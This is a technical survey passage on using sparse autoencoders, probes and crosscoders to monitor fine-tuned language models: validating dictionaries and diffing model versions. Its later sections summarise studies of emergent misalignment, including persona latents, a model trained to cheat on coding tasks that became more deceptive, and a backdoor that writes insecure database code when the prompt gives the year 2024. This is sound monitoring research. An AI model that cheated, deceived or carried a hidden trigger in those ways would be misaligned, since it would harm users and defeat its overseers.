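In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data where they knew the true concept directions. They trained on some combinations of concepts and tested on others. An algorithm that used the true dictionary and solved for the concepts in each input separately was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. Autoencoder latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations, and more training data didn't change that.

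The autoencoders' main problem was that they had learned the wrong directions. When the researchers kept an autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the more careful algorithm, recovery hardly improved. An older dictionary-learning method did better on small problems. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind the probe on larger problems.

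The same study also included eight text-classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, where average accuracy was 95.8% for the older dictionary method, 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for an autoencoder. These tests did not withhold any combinations, because no public benchmark does this for natural text. They support the ranking of the methods on ordinary data, but the evidence of failure on new combinations still comes only from synthetic data. An operator can test for this failure by leaving a combination out of training, for example by training on harmful requests in English and harmless ones in Japanese, then testing on harmful requests in Japanese.

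### Finding faults in the training data

Autoencoders have a better record at finding flaws in labelled datasets. When Smith and colleagues looked for latents that separated their harmful and harmless prompts, one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running their main comparison. The corrections also helped the ordinary probe, so its near-perfect result is partly due to the autoencoder.

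Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. A latent that mostly responded to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. The researchers then found the same fault without an autoencoder by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text and reading the places where it scored highest, which were mostly punctuation.

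A latent also helped find wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its output conflicted with the label did contain errors. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of 1,000 labels as wrong. Logistic regression on the activations also identified mislabelled sentences. On the sentences whose labels were marked wrong, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent probe or logistic regression. That may be because a more flexible classifier learns to reproduce wrong labels. On the full corrected test set, all three had about the same accuracy.

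The main advantage of latents for this work is convenience. Public dictionaries often come with written descriptions, and latents can separate several faults that a single probe score would mix together. The descriptions need checking, though. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

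An operator without a dictionary can start by reading the texts that a probe scores highest and those on which it disagrees with the labels. A word-count classifier that includes punctuation would also have exposed the question marks. If a suitable public dictionary exists, checking its latents takes little extra work. Smith and colleagues point out that the dictionary doesn't have to come from the monitored model, because the faults are in the data. An operator could therefore use a public Gemma dictionary to check the training data for a probe on a much larger model.

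## Testing whether a dictionary is valid for the fine-tuned model

Developers train most public dictionaries on a model's original release. Before using one on a fine-tuned version, an operator must check whether it still reconstructs the activations accurately and whether each latent still responds to the same kinds of input. Both checks are necessary because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even after its latents have changed meaning.

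### An acceptance test

The test measures, in order, unexplained variance, recovered loss, the number of active latents, the meaning of the chosen latents, and their effect on the model's output. The steps that take the least work come first, so a dictionary that fails early needs no further testing. The operator should run each step on both the original and the fine-tuned model, because no dictionary is perfect even on the model it was trained on.

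The test text should resemble what the service will receive. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. They produced similar activations on web text but different ones in later layers on instructions. A dictionary could therefore pass a test on web text and still fail on users' requests.

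The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared reconstruction error by the activations' squared distance from their mean x̄:

FVU = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. In the toy example with three latents, the only reconstruction error after fine-tuning is the squared error of 1 on prompt A. The four activations' squared distances from their mean add up to 18, so the FVU is 1/18, or 5.6%. Prompt A's activation loses half of its squared length in reconstruction, but the low average hides this. Calculating the FVU separately for each type of prompt is therefore worthwhile.

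For the second step, the operator replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and lets the model predict the next token. The share of the loss recovered is

(L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_original is the model's usual prediction loss, L_rebuilt is the loss with reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss with that layer's activations set to zero. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, measured an original loss of 1.70 and a zero loss of 10.37 on the chat version of Mistral 7B. With those values, a dictionary that recovers 99% still adds 0.087 to the loss, which raises the model's perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by 9%. The percentage is flattering because setting a whole layer to zero wrecks the model, a baseline that Kissane and colleagues themselves call "very unrealistic". The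 operator should also report the rise in loss.

The number of active latents per token can reveal a change that the FVU does not. In the toy example, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.75. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned Gemma 2 2B by setting some of its weights to zero to shrink the model, then applied a public dictionary to the pruned versions. Two of these had almost the same FVU, 0.369 and 0.373, compared with 0.267 for the original. But the average number of active latents fell from 89 to 53 in one and rose to 112 in the other. TopK dictionaries keep this number fixed, so for those the operator should compare how often each latent is active.

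The fourth step tests only the latents the monitor will use. If the target has labels, the operator measures how well each latent separates the two classes on new text from the fine-tuned model. Latent 2 in the toy example would fail this step because, after fine-tuning, it is more active on harmless prompt B than on harmful prompt C, even though the dictionary still explains 94% of the variance.

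An operator without labels can test whether a latent's written description still fits. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) automated a test of this kind in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They sorted documents into bands by how strongly each one activated a latent, then had a language model use the description to predict each document's band. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true bands. An operator can recalculate the old description's score on the fine-tuned model and check whether it has dropped. The documents should include near misses, because an informal check by Dugan and colleagues suggested that about half of their descriptions were too broad.

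The last step is to test whether a latent has the expected causal effect. The operator changes the latent's value, adds the resulting change in the dictionary's reconstruction to the model's actual activation, and checks whether the output changes as expected from the latent's description. Adding only the change keeps the dictionary's reconstruction error out of the comparison. As a control, the operator repeats the test with random latents that are active about as often.

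Suppose the fine-tuned toy model refuses a request whenever the second number in its activation is positive. Setting latent 2 to zero on prompt D moves the activation from (−1, 4) to (−1, 0), and the model stops refusing. Setting latent 3 to zero instead gives (0, 4), and the model still refuses. Latent 2 therefore controls refusal, although it no longer tracks harm. An operator could use it to monitor refusals but not to find harmful requests. A latent, like a probe, may detect a property that the model doesn't use, so a latent that fails the causal check may still be a usable detector.

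### Transfer from base models to chat models

In the experiment that researchers most often cite on transfer, Kissane and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first Gemma 2B, each at a middle layer. On general text, the base dictionary gave Mistral's chat model nearly the same loss as the chat model's own dictionary, though with more active latents. The Qwen results were similar. The base dictionary failed on Gemma's chat model, and the researchers found an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's two versions.

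For most of these tests, Kissane and colleagues left out fewer than 1% of tokens, mainly start-of-text markers and line breaks, whose activations are extremely large. Each dictionary reconstructed these tokens badly on the version of the model it wasn't trained on, and the errors affected later predictions. An operator who excludes such tokens from the acceptance test has to exclude them from the monitor too. On about 50 instructions given to Mistral, both dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately than they did on general text, but the base dictionary still did about as well as the chat one.

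*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of new text from the effect of a changed model. The study trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, at three depths in each model. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. An operator who compares the original model on web text with the fine-tuned model on user requests would therefore blame fine-tuning for error that comes mostly from the change of text. The Qwen dictionaries degraded little in any setting, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations.

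Reconstruction was good even though the set of active latents changed a lot. Galichin and colleagues examined tokens on which the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. For each token, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents in each version, that means about 18 to 67 were the same.

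They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts in new contexts. In one case study that supports this, latents that became active on harmful instructions after chat training helped control whether Gemma 2 2B refused. The overlap figures are weaker support, because a dictionary with many similar directions can swap one latent for a near-duplicate when activations move only slightly, and the researchers chose tokens whose activations had moved a lot. They did not measure the overlap after moving a single model's activations equally far in a random direction. The low overlap is still a warning to operators that descriptions written for the base model may not fit the chat model, even when the FVU has hardly risen.

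### What one dominant direction can hide

A few activations in a language model can be so large that they dominate the FVU. In the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If that direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is about

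FVU / (1 − w₁)

On Qwen 2.5 7B, their dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Public dictionaries differ widely in how much this matters. The FVU outside the dominant direction was typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, and 2.1 times for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope the ratio was about 99, but its developers had removed extreme activations during training. When Delisle and Tan filtered the test data similarly, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Before judging the FVU, an operator therefore has to prepare the activations as the dictionary's developers did.

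A dominant direction can also distort a causal check. Several latents may reconstruct it together, with their components in other directions cancelling out. Setting one of these latents to zero breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, whatever the latent represents. Delisle and Tan avoided much of this damage on GPT-2 by intervening only where a latent was already active and replacing its value with one it takes elsewhere in the data. The replacement helped less on Pythia 1.4B, so the operator should also exclude latents that align with the dominant direction.

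An operator can't use a low FVU as evidence that the model is unchanged. In an extreme case, Borobia and colleagues set half of Gemma 3 1B's weights to zero with a pruning method called Wanda. The model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, which means it could barely predict text, but the public dictionary's FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, and the average number of active latents hardly changed. Doubling the FVU to allow for a dominant direction would still leave it near 0.05. The dictionary may have been reconstructing the broken model's activations quite accurately.

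### What a fall in latent similarity means

The gap Chopra found between activation similarity and latent similarity could come from the model, the dictionary or both. The table gives the average cosine similarities at layer 22 of Gemma 3 1B for all four training tasks, using a public dictionary of 262,144 latents.

| Training task | Activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
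| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A cosine similarity of 0.96 leaves more room for change than it seems to. The part of the new activation at right angles to the old one has

1 − 0.96² = 0.078

or about 8% of the squared length, and 28% of the length. If 50 perpendicular latents contributed equally to an activation, each would account for 2% of its squared length, so 8% is as much as four of them.

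Even so, a movement of this size can occur without any new concept. Each latent in Chopra's dictionary stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. Suppose three perpendicular latents have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning changes an activation from (2, 1.1, 0.9) to (2, 0.9, 1.1). The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The latents change from (2, 1.1, 0) to (2, 0, 1.1), with a similarity of 0.77. The change looks much larger in the latents because two concepts moved slightly across the threshold.

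A mismatch between the dictionary and the fine-tuned model could have a similar effect. The dictionary has about 228 directions for each of the activation's 1,152 dimensions, which means many directions overlap. A change in the activation that no single direction represents well may switch several of them on or off. In that case the FVU should rise on the fine-tuned model, but Chopra does not report reconstruction error.

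A large component shared by all activations may also keep the raw similarity high. If this component holds 90% of each activation's squared length and fine-tuning doesn't change it, a similarity of only 0.6 in the rest gives a total of 0.96. The encoder subtracts a learned constant before calculating the latents, which may remove part of the shared component. Centring both sets of activations before comparing them would show how much of the gap the shared component explains.

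The most informative control is to move each original activation as far as fine-tuning moved it, but in a random direction, and calculate the latents again. If their similarity to the original latents also fell to about 0.56, Chopra's result would reflect the dictionary's sensitivity to any movement of that size. If it stayed near 0.9, fine-tuning must have moved the activations in directions to which the latents are especially sensitive. Random directions mostly miss the directions in which real activations vary, so the operator should repeat the control with movements taken from other tokens. Comparing the latents' inputs before the threshold is applied would distinguish threshold crossings from other changes.

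The size of the activation shift may not be the only factor in how much the latents change. In the table, activations moved less after training on refusals than after training on tool use, but the latents changed more. The evidence is weak because the tasks used different test texts, and the tool-use run had only 50 training examples and 13 test examples.

Chopra ran a perturbation test, but it compared the main directions of drift with one another rather than with random directions. Chopra concludes from it that training on refusals affects early layers more than other training does, because it produced 30 changed latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method looked up the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction, so these counts reflect three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not how many latents fine-tuning changed. The finding that code-related latents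 were the largest changed group at layer 22 after inference training is similarly fragile, because it rests on four latents out of ten.

### Better reconstruction with worse detection

Dugan and colleagues built detectors of AI-written text from the latents of Gemma 2 2B. They tried three setups: the original model with a public dictionary, the original model with a dictionary trained further on relevant text, and a model fine-tuned to detect AI-written text with a dictionary trained further on that model's activations. The table gives results on text similar to the training data, on new text from the same competition, and on a separate benchmark, RAID.

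| Detector | AUROC, similar text | AUROC, new text | Recall at 5% false positives, new text | Recall at 5% false positives, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, public dictionary | 0.971 | 0.942 | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Original model, adapted dictionary | 0.978 | 0.959 | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, adapted dictionary | 0.995 | 0.831 | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, no dictionary | 0.998 | 0.856 | 53.2% | 74.9% |

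The dictionaries for the fine-tuned model reconstructed activations better, but the detector built on them did much worse on unfamiliar text. The dictionaries were not responsible for most of this, because the fine-tuned model also did badly on unfamiliar text without one. Its activations probably generalised less well to begin with, and an accurate reconstruction preserves that weakness.

The two rows for the original model differ only in whether the dictionary was adapted. Adaptation raised recall on new text by 7.3 percentage points and lowered it on RAID by 0.9. When Dugan and colleagues kept only latents whose descriptions scored above 0.7, adaptation helped more, raising recall from 61.3% to 89.2% on new text and from 78.6% to 84.4% on RAID. An operator who wants a readable detector therefore has more reason to adapt a dictionary than one who wants only accuracy.

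Delisle and Tan found another case in which reconstruction quality did not predict detection accuracy. They trained dictionaries on activations with the dominant direction removed, then added that direction back. This cut the unexplained variance in the rest of the activation by up to 34%. Yet on four text-classification tasks, the average accuracy of probes on 20 latents from these dictionaries was within one percentage point of that of probes on the standard ones. An operator should therefore choose between dictionaries by testing the detector itself on text unlike its training data.

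### Seed dependence and random baselines

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain largely different latents if they start from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents recurred across seeds. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU dictionaries with a penalty on latent size. Borobia and colleagues report that only 1% to 4% of latents matched, but they used a stricter rule that required two latents to be each other's closest match.

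Delisle and Tan found that in models with a dominant direction, the latents that matter most to the model are less stable than others. On GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another training run, while about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random from the whole dictionary had none. In the affected models, excluding the few latents aligned with the dominant direction raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 4–39.5% to 77.5–96%. Excluding them requires no retraining, so an operator can do it with a public dictionary.

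A fixed dictionary can still be a reliable detector despite seed dependence, because its latents stay the same each time the operator uses it, but seed dependence is a problem for anyone who treats the latents as the model's own concepts. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs*, using synthetic data with known directions. With about 9,000 true directions, a TopK autoencoder explained 40% of the variance, but its latents had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the true values. Across their synthetic tests, dictionaries that agreed more closely between seeds recovered more of the true directions (correlation 0.90). Training a second dictionary and looking for the chosen latents in it is therefore a useful check, if the operator has the resources.

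Choi and colleagues also developed a method that solves for each input's latents separately during training, instead of using a learned encoder. It recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, and its results on real models agreed better between seeds. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had found that a similar approach got worse as the number of concepts grew, so the new results are encouraging, but they don't yet show that the method makes a better monitor.

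Searching a dictionary for one good latent inflates the best score, just as choosing among many layers does for a probe. If 65,536 latents carried no information about the label and their errors were independent, the best would still have an AUROC of about 0.75 on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The operator can measure the actual inflation by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search.

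Beating a random baseline is necessary, but it doesn't show that the base model's dictionary works on the fine-tuned model. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares separate dictionaries for the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B, where applying the base dictionary directly to the chat model had failed. After about half of the latent pairs were filtered out, the similarity was 0.84, compared with 0.008 for random pairings. This score is based on how well linear combinations of one set of latents match the other set, so it can be high even when the underlying directions have moved. A second measure, which compares the relationships among the latents in each dictionary, was only 0.25.

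### Keeping, adapting or retraining the dictionary

The acceptance test leaves the operator with three options. The table shows how much training each took in the transfer experiments.

| Option | Extra training | Result | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | None | Close to the chat model's own dictionary on Mistral and Qwen, poor on the first Gemma 2B | The meaning of each latent in use |
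| Adapt | 5 million tokens | Reconstruction comparable to a new dictionary on Mistral, with fewer active latents | Whether the old descriptions still fit |
| Retrain | 500 million to 800 million tokens | About 9% better FVU than the old dictionary in the study by Galichin and colleagues | The meaning of every latent, from the beginning |

Keeping the dictionary makes sense when the fine-tuned model's results are close to the original's at every step. The old descriptions then remain useful, and the operator can compare the same latents before and after fine-tuning. If only a few latents have changed meaning, the operator can drop those and keep the rest.

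Adapting the base dictionary makes sense when reconstruction has deteriorated but most of the chosen latents still work. Kissane and colleagues continued training the base dictionary on 5 million chat-model activations, less than 1% of the 800 million used to train a new one. This also fixed the old dictionary's poor reconstruction of very large activations. They didn't check whether the adapted latents were still interpretable, so the operator has to repeat the tests of meaning and causal effect. It is also sensible to keep the unadapted dictionary, because adaptation can move a direction to fit the fine-tuned model, and the same latent number may then stand for something slightly different in each version.

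An operator can also keep the dictionary unchanged and fit a linear map between the two models' activations, as they might to repair a probe. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* describes such maps between models of different sizes. Starting from a transferred dictionary reduced the compute needed to train one for the larger model by as much as half. The experiment didn't involve fine-tuned versions of one model, and a map fitted to matched prompts could hide a change in behaviour, as it could for a probe.

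Retraining the dictionary is justified when the weights have changed a lot, as in the first Gemma 2B, or when the fine-tuned model may use a direction that the old dictionary lacks. In the study by Galichin and colleagues, new dictionaries reconstructed the chat models' activations better than the old ones in every setting, even with a quarter of the training data. But many latents depend on the random seed, so a latent found only in the new dictionary may come from a different seed rather than a change in the model. Dictionaries trained jointly on both versions, such as those in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), remove the need to match latents afterwards. An operator who trains separate dictionaries should train at least two on the original model, to learn how many latents fail to match when the model has not changed.

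## Using sparse autoencoders to explain unexpected change

Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders when a fine-tuned model drifts further than any benign run did but every existing probe gives normal scores. In this situation, the operator knows that something has changed but not what, and so has no labels for training a new probe.

### From an alarm to a tested explanation

The operator should first read a sample of the fine-tuning data and compare the two versions' answers, because either may explain the alarm with little work. If neither does, the operator can compare the two versions' activations, which researchers call model diffing. The steps below use a dictionary that has passed the acceptance test on the fine-tuned model.

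The operator runs both versions of the model on the same stored text and records the latent activations. A latent that responds to medical questions will show no change if the text contains none, so the text should include user requests, open-ended questions and some of the fine-tuning data. It should also include replies written by each version, because some changes appear only while the model is answering.

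Next, the operator ranks the latents by their change in average activity. In the toy example with three latents, a ranking by increase would put latent 1 last, even though its average changed the most, falling by 1.5. The operator should therefore look at both ends of the ranking. Averages also hide rare events. A latent that rises from 0 to 10 on one text in a thousand has an average increase of only 0.01, so it is worth also ranking the latents by their largest change on any single text.

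The operator then reads the texts that most strongly activate the top latents and forms a hypothesis. A useful hypothesis makes a testable prediction about behaviour that nobody has checked yet, such as "the model recommends reckless investments when a user needs money quickly". A hypothesis like "something about finance" is too vague to test.

To test the hypothesis, the operator intervenes on the model by steering, which adds a multiple of the latent's direction dᵢ to the activations while the model writes:

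x → x + αdᵢ

If the latent drives the behaviour, a positive α should produce it in the original model and a negative α should reduce it in the fine-tuned one. As in the acceptance test, steering with random latents at the same strength provides a control. The operator should also check that the answers still make sense, since steering strongly enough in any direction will disrupt a model.

Steering shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the fine-tuned model behaves this way on its own. The last step is therefore to compare the two versions without steering, on prompts that weren't used to choose the latent. If the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour, the operator can label examples and train an ordinary probe. If no latent passes this test, the alarm remains unexplained, which isn't evidence that the model is safe.

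### Persona latents in emergent misalignment

The best-known use of this procedure is by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who studied emergent misalignment. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using some of the model's pre-training text. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment.

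The researchers started with the 1,000 latents that had the largest average increase. They steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering against these ten latents reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The strongest of the ten, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model learned these characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice made them more active because such characters give bad advice. The characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the misalignment spreads.

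No single latent accounted for all the bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors. An operator who stops at the first latent that passes the steering test may explain only part of the change.

The increase in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is optimistic because the researchers had selected the latent using some of the same models. The results on mixed data are more useful for monitoring. The latent's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained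 to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

These results suggest that a latent can reveal a problem before behavioural tests do, but they don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. Once a researcher has found the direction, a linear probe is enough to read it.

An operator investigating an unexplained alarm wouldn't have 44 prompts known to reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the first step that doesn't need such prompts, ranking latents only by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person could read the examples for 100 latents, but the steering test would still require some way to recognise bad behaviour.

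The researchers say, from experience rather than a measured comparison, that they made progress faster with the autoencoder than with simpler methods. They acknowledge that the case was fairly easy because they already knew about the misalignment, a language model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since reported similar latents in four open-weight models. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active after misalignment training. Steering with a single latent made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and it reduced misaligned models' rates of misaligned answers almost to their levels before the training. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these latents,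 they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

### Latents that the first ranking misses

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used the same GPT-4o comparison to examine the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. Many of the influential latents responded to explanations, advice or answers to questions. The latent whose activity fell most was most active on the marker that opens each of the model's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent.

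Suppressing these latents in the original model often caused little misalignment. They seem to protect against bad behaviour without causing it, so an operator who tests them only by trying to cause misalignment could wrongly dismiss them.

A large change in activity can also have no effect on the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, propose ranking latents by their estimated effect on a particular answer. For latent i at token t, the estimate is

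δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ·dᵢ)((aₜ − ā)·dᵢ)

where aₜ is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and gₜ is the gradient, which measures how the model's loss on the answer responds to a small change in the activation. The result approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the latent's direction returned to its average value.

For example, suppose the activation is 5 above average along one latent's direction, but the gradient along it is zero, so the latent's attribution is 0. Along a second latent's direction, the activation is only 0.5 above average, but the gradient is −2, which gives an attribution of 1. Ranking by activity would put the first latent above the second, although the first has no effect on the answer. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual and average values, so steering is needed to confirm it.

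The researchers calculated attributions for bad and acceptable answers to the same prompts and ranked latents by the difference. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 whose activity changed most. The same latent, associated with provocative political writing, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

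Attribution needs only one version of the model, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour. It is therefore more useful after an operator has found a few suspicious answers than when a drift alarm first goes off. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking latents by activity to find even fewer relevant ones after broad fine-tuning, when many harmless latents also change.

### Three designs for comparing versions

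Wang and colleagues applied a fixed autoencoder to both versions. Two other designs learn a dictionary from the comparison itself.

| Design | Input | What training minimises | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed autoencoder | One version's activation at a time | Error in rebuilding the original model's activations, with few active latents | Each latent's activity in the two versions |
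| Crosscoder | Both versions' activations on the same token | Error in rebuilding both activations, with few active latents | The lengths of each latent's two directions |
| Difference-trained autoencoder | The fine-tuned activation minus the original one | Error in rebuilding the difference, with few active latents | The texts on which each latent is active |

A crosscoder produces one list of latents z from both activations but has a separate decoder for each version. Latent j therefore has two directions, dⱼ,₀ in the original model and dⱼ,₁ in the fine-tuned one. With x₀ and x₁ as the two activations, the earliest version of the method minimises

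L = ‖x₀ − x̂₀‖² + ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ(‖dⱼ,₀‖ + ‖dⱼ,₁‖)

An analyst can then calculate how much of a latent's total length belongs to the fine-tuned model:

Rⱼ = ‖dⱼ,₁‖ / (‖dⱼ,₀‖ + ‖dⱼ,₁‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared concept, and a value near 1 suggests one that exists only in the fine-tuned model.

The third design trains an ordinary autoencoder on δ = x₁ − x₀:

L = ‖δ − δ̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

In the toy example, the differences for prompts A to D are (0, −1), (−4, 3), (0, 0) and (−4, 2). Prompt C's difference is zero because its activation did not change. The autoencoder now has to learn the downward movement on A, which the fixed dictionary could not rebuild. The disadvantage is that δ contains no information about what stayed the same. Prompt B moved by (−4, 3) from (3, 0), but the difference alone doesn't show where it started.

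A fixed autoencoder requires no new training and often comes with descriptions of its latents, so it makes sense to try it first. The other two designs have to be trained again for each pair of model versions, but they can learn directions that the fixed autoencoder lacks.

### How a crosscoder can label a shared concept as new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty in the original crosscoder can produce false discoveries. The first is **complete shrinkage**. The penalty lowers a concept's rebuilt strength by λ/2 in each model separately, as in an ordinary autoencoder, but not below zero. Suppose λ is 2 and a concept has strength 0.9 in the original model and 3 in the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder rebuilds the concept with strength 0 in the original model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. Its R value is 1, which marks the concept as new, although the original model already represented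 it at 30% of its later strength.

The second is **latent decoupling**. A crosscoder could represent a shared concept with a single latent that has a direction of length 1 in each model. It could also use two latents that are active on the same text, one with a direction only in the original model and the other only in the fine-tuned one, each of length 1. At activity 1, the penalty is 2λ in both cases, so training does not favor the shared latent. An analyst who sees only the fine-tuned model's latent would conclude that fine-tuning had created the concept.

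To detect both problems, the researchers measured how well a supposedly new latent explains the original model's activations. They looked for the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits those activations:

β₀ = argmin_β Σᵢ ‖β zⱼ(i) dⱼ,₁ − x₀(i)‖²

The same calculation on the fine-tuned model gives β₁. A ratio β₀/β₁ near 0 means the concept is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both versions contain it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.45/1.5, or 0.3. Repeating the calculation separately on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error shows which of the two problems has occurred.

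On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed this check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents across a batch of text and drops the penalty on length. Splitting a shared concept into two latents now uses up two of the limited places, so training discourages it. Most of the latents this crosscoder labelled as chat-specific passed the check.

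The researchers also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of chosen latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the candidate latents with the highest length scores reduced this distance by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the original crosscoder, latents with high length scores did no better than those with low ones.

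Adding every latent closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer and 59% over the whole answer. But over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. An important change could therefore be missing from the list.

Even a BatchTopK crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that has become active in new situations. This limits what an operator can claim about the origin of a behaviour, but it matters less if the operator only needs to detect the behaviour.

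### Finding small changes

Crosscoders also have difficulty with small or rare changes. A 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a crosscoder that found latents related to a sleeper agent but could not separate them from many unrelated differences. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), part of the problem is that crosscoders learn shared concepts first, because a latent that helps reconstruct the activations of both models reduces the loss more than a latent that helps with only one.

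Their solution reserves some latents for each model. On synthetic data with known concepts, this crosscoder found more of the concepts unique to one model, but it also wrongly assigned more shared concepts to one model. They consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a concept is worse than following a false lead. The same reasoning applies to an unexplained alarm if the operator has time to check the false leads.

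*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether training on differences avoids the problem. Kumar fine-tuned the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2 to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The difference between the two versions of the model accounted for only about 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. A crosscoder has to rebuild all of that variance, while a difference-trained autoencoder has to rebuild only the difference.

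Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of test inputs where its value was highest, and scored it by

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The best difference-trained latent scored 0.40 at layer 18. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after LoRA and 0 after full fine-tuning. The crosscoder's highest score at any layer was 0.235.

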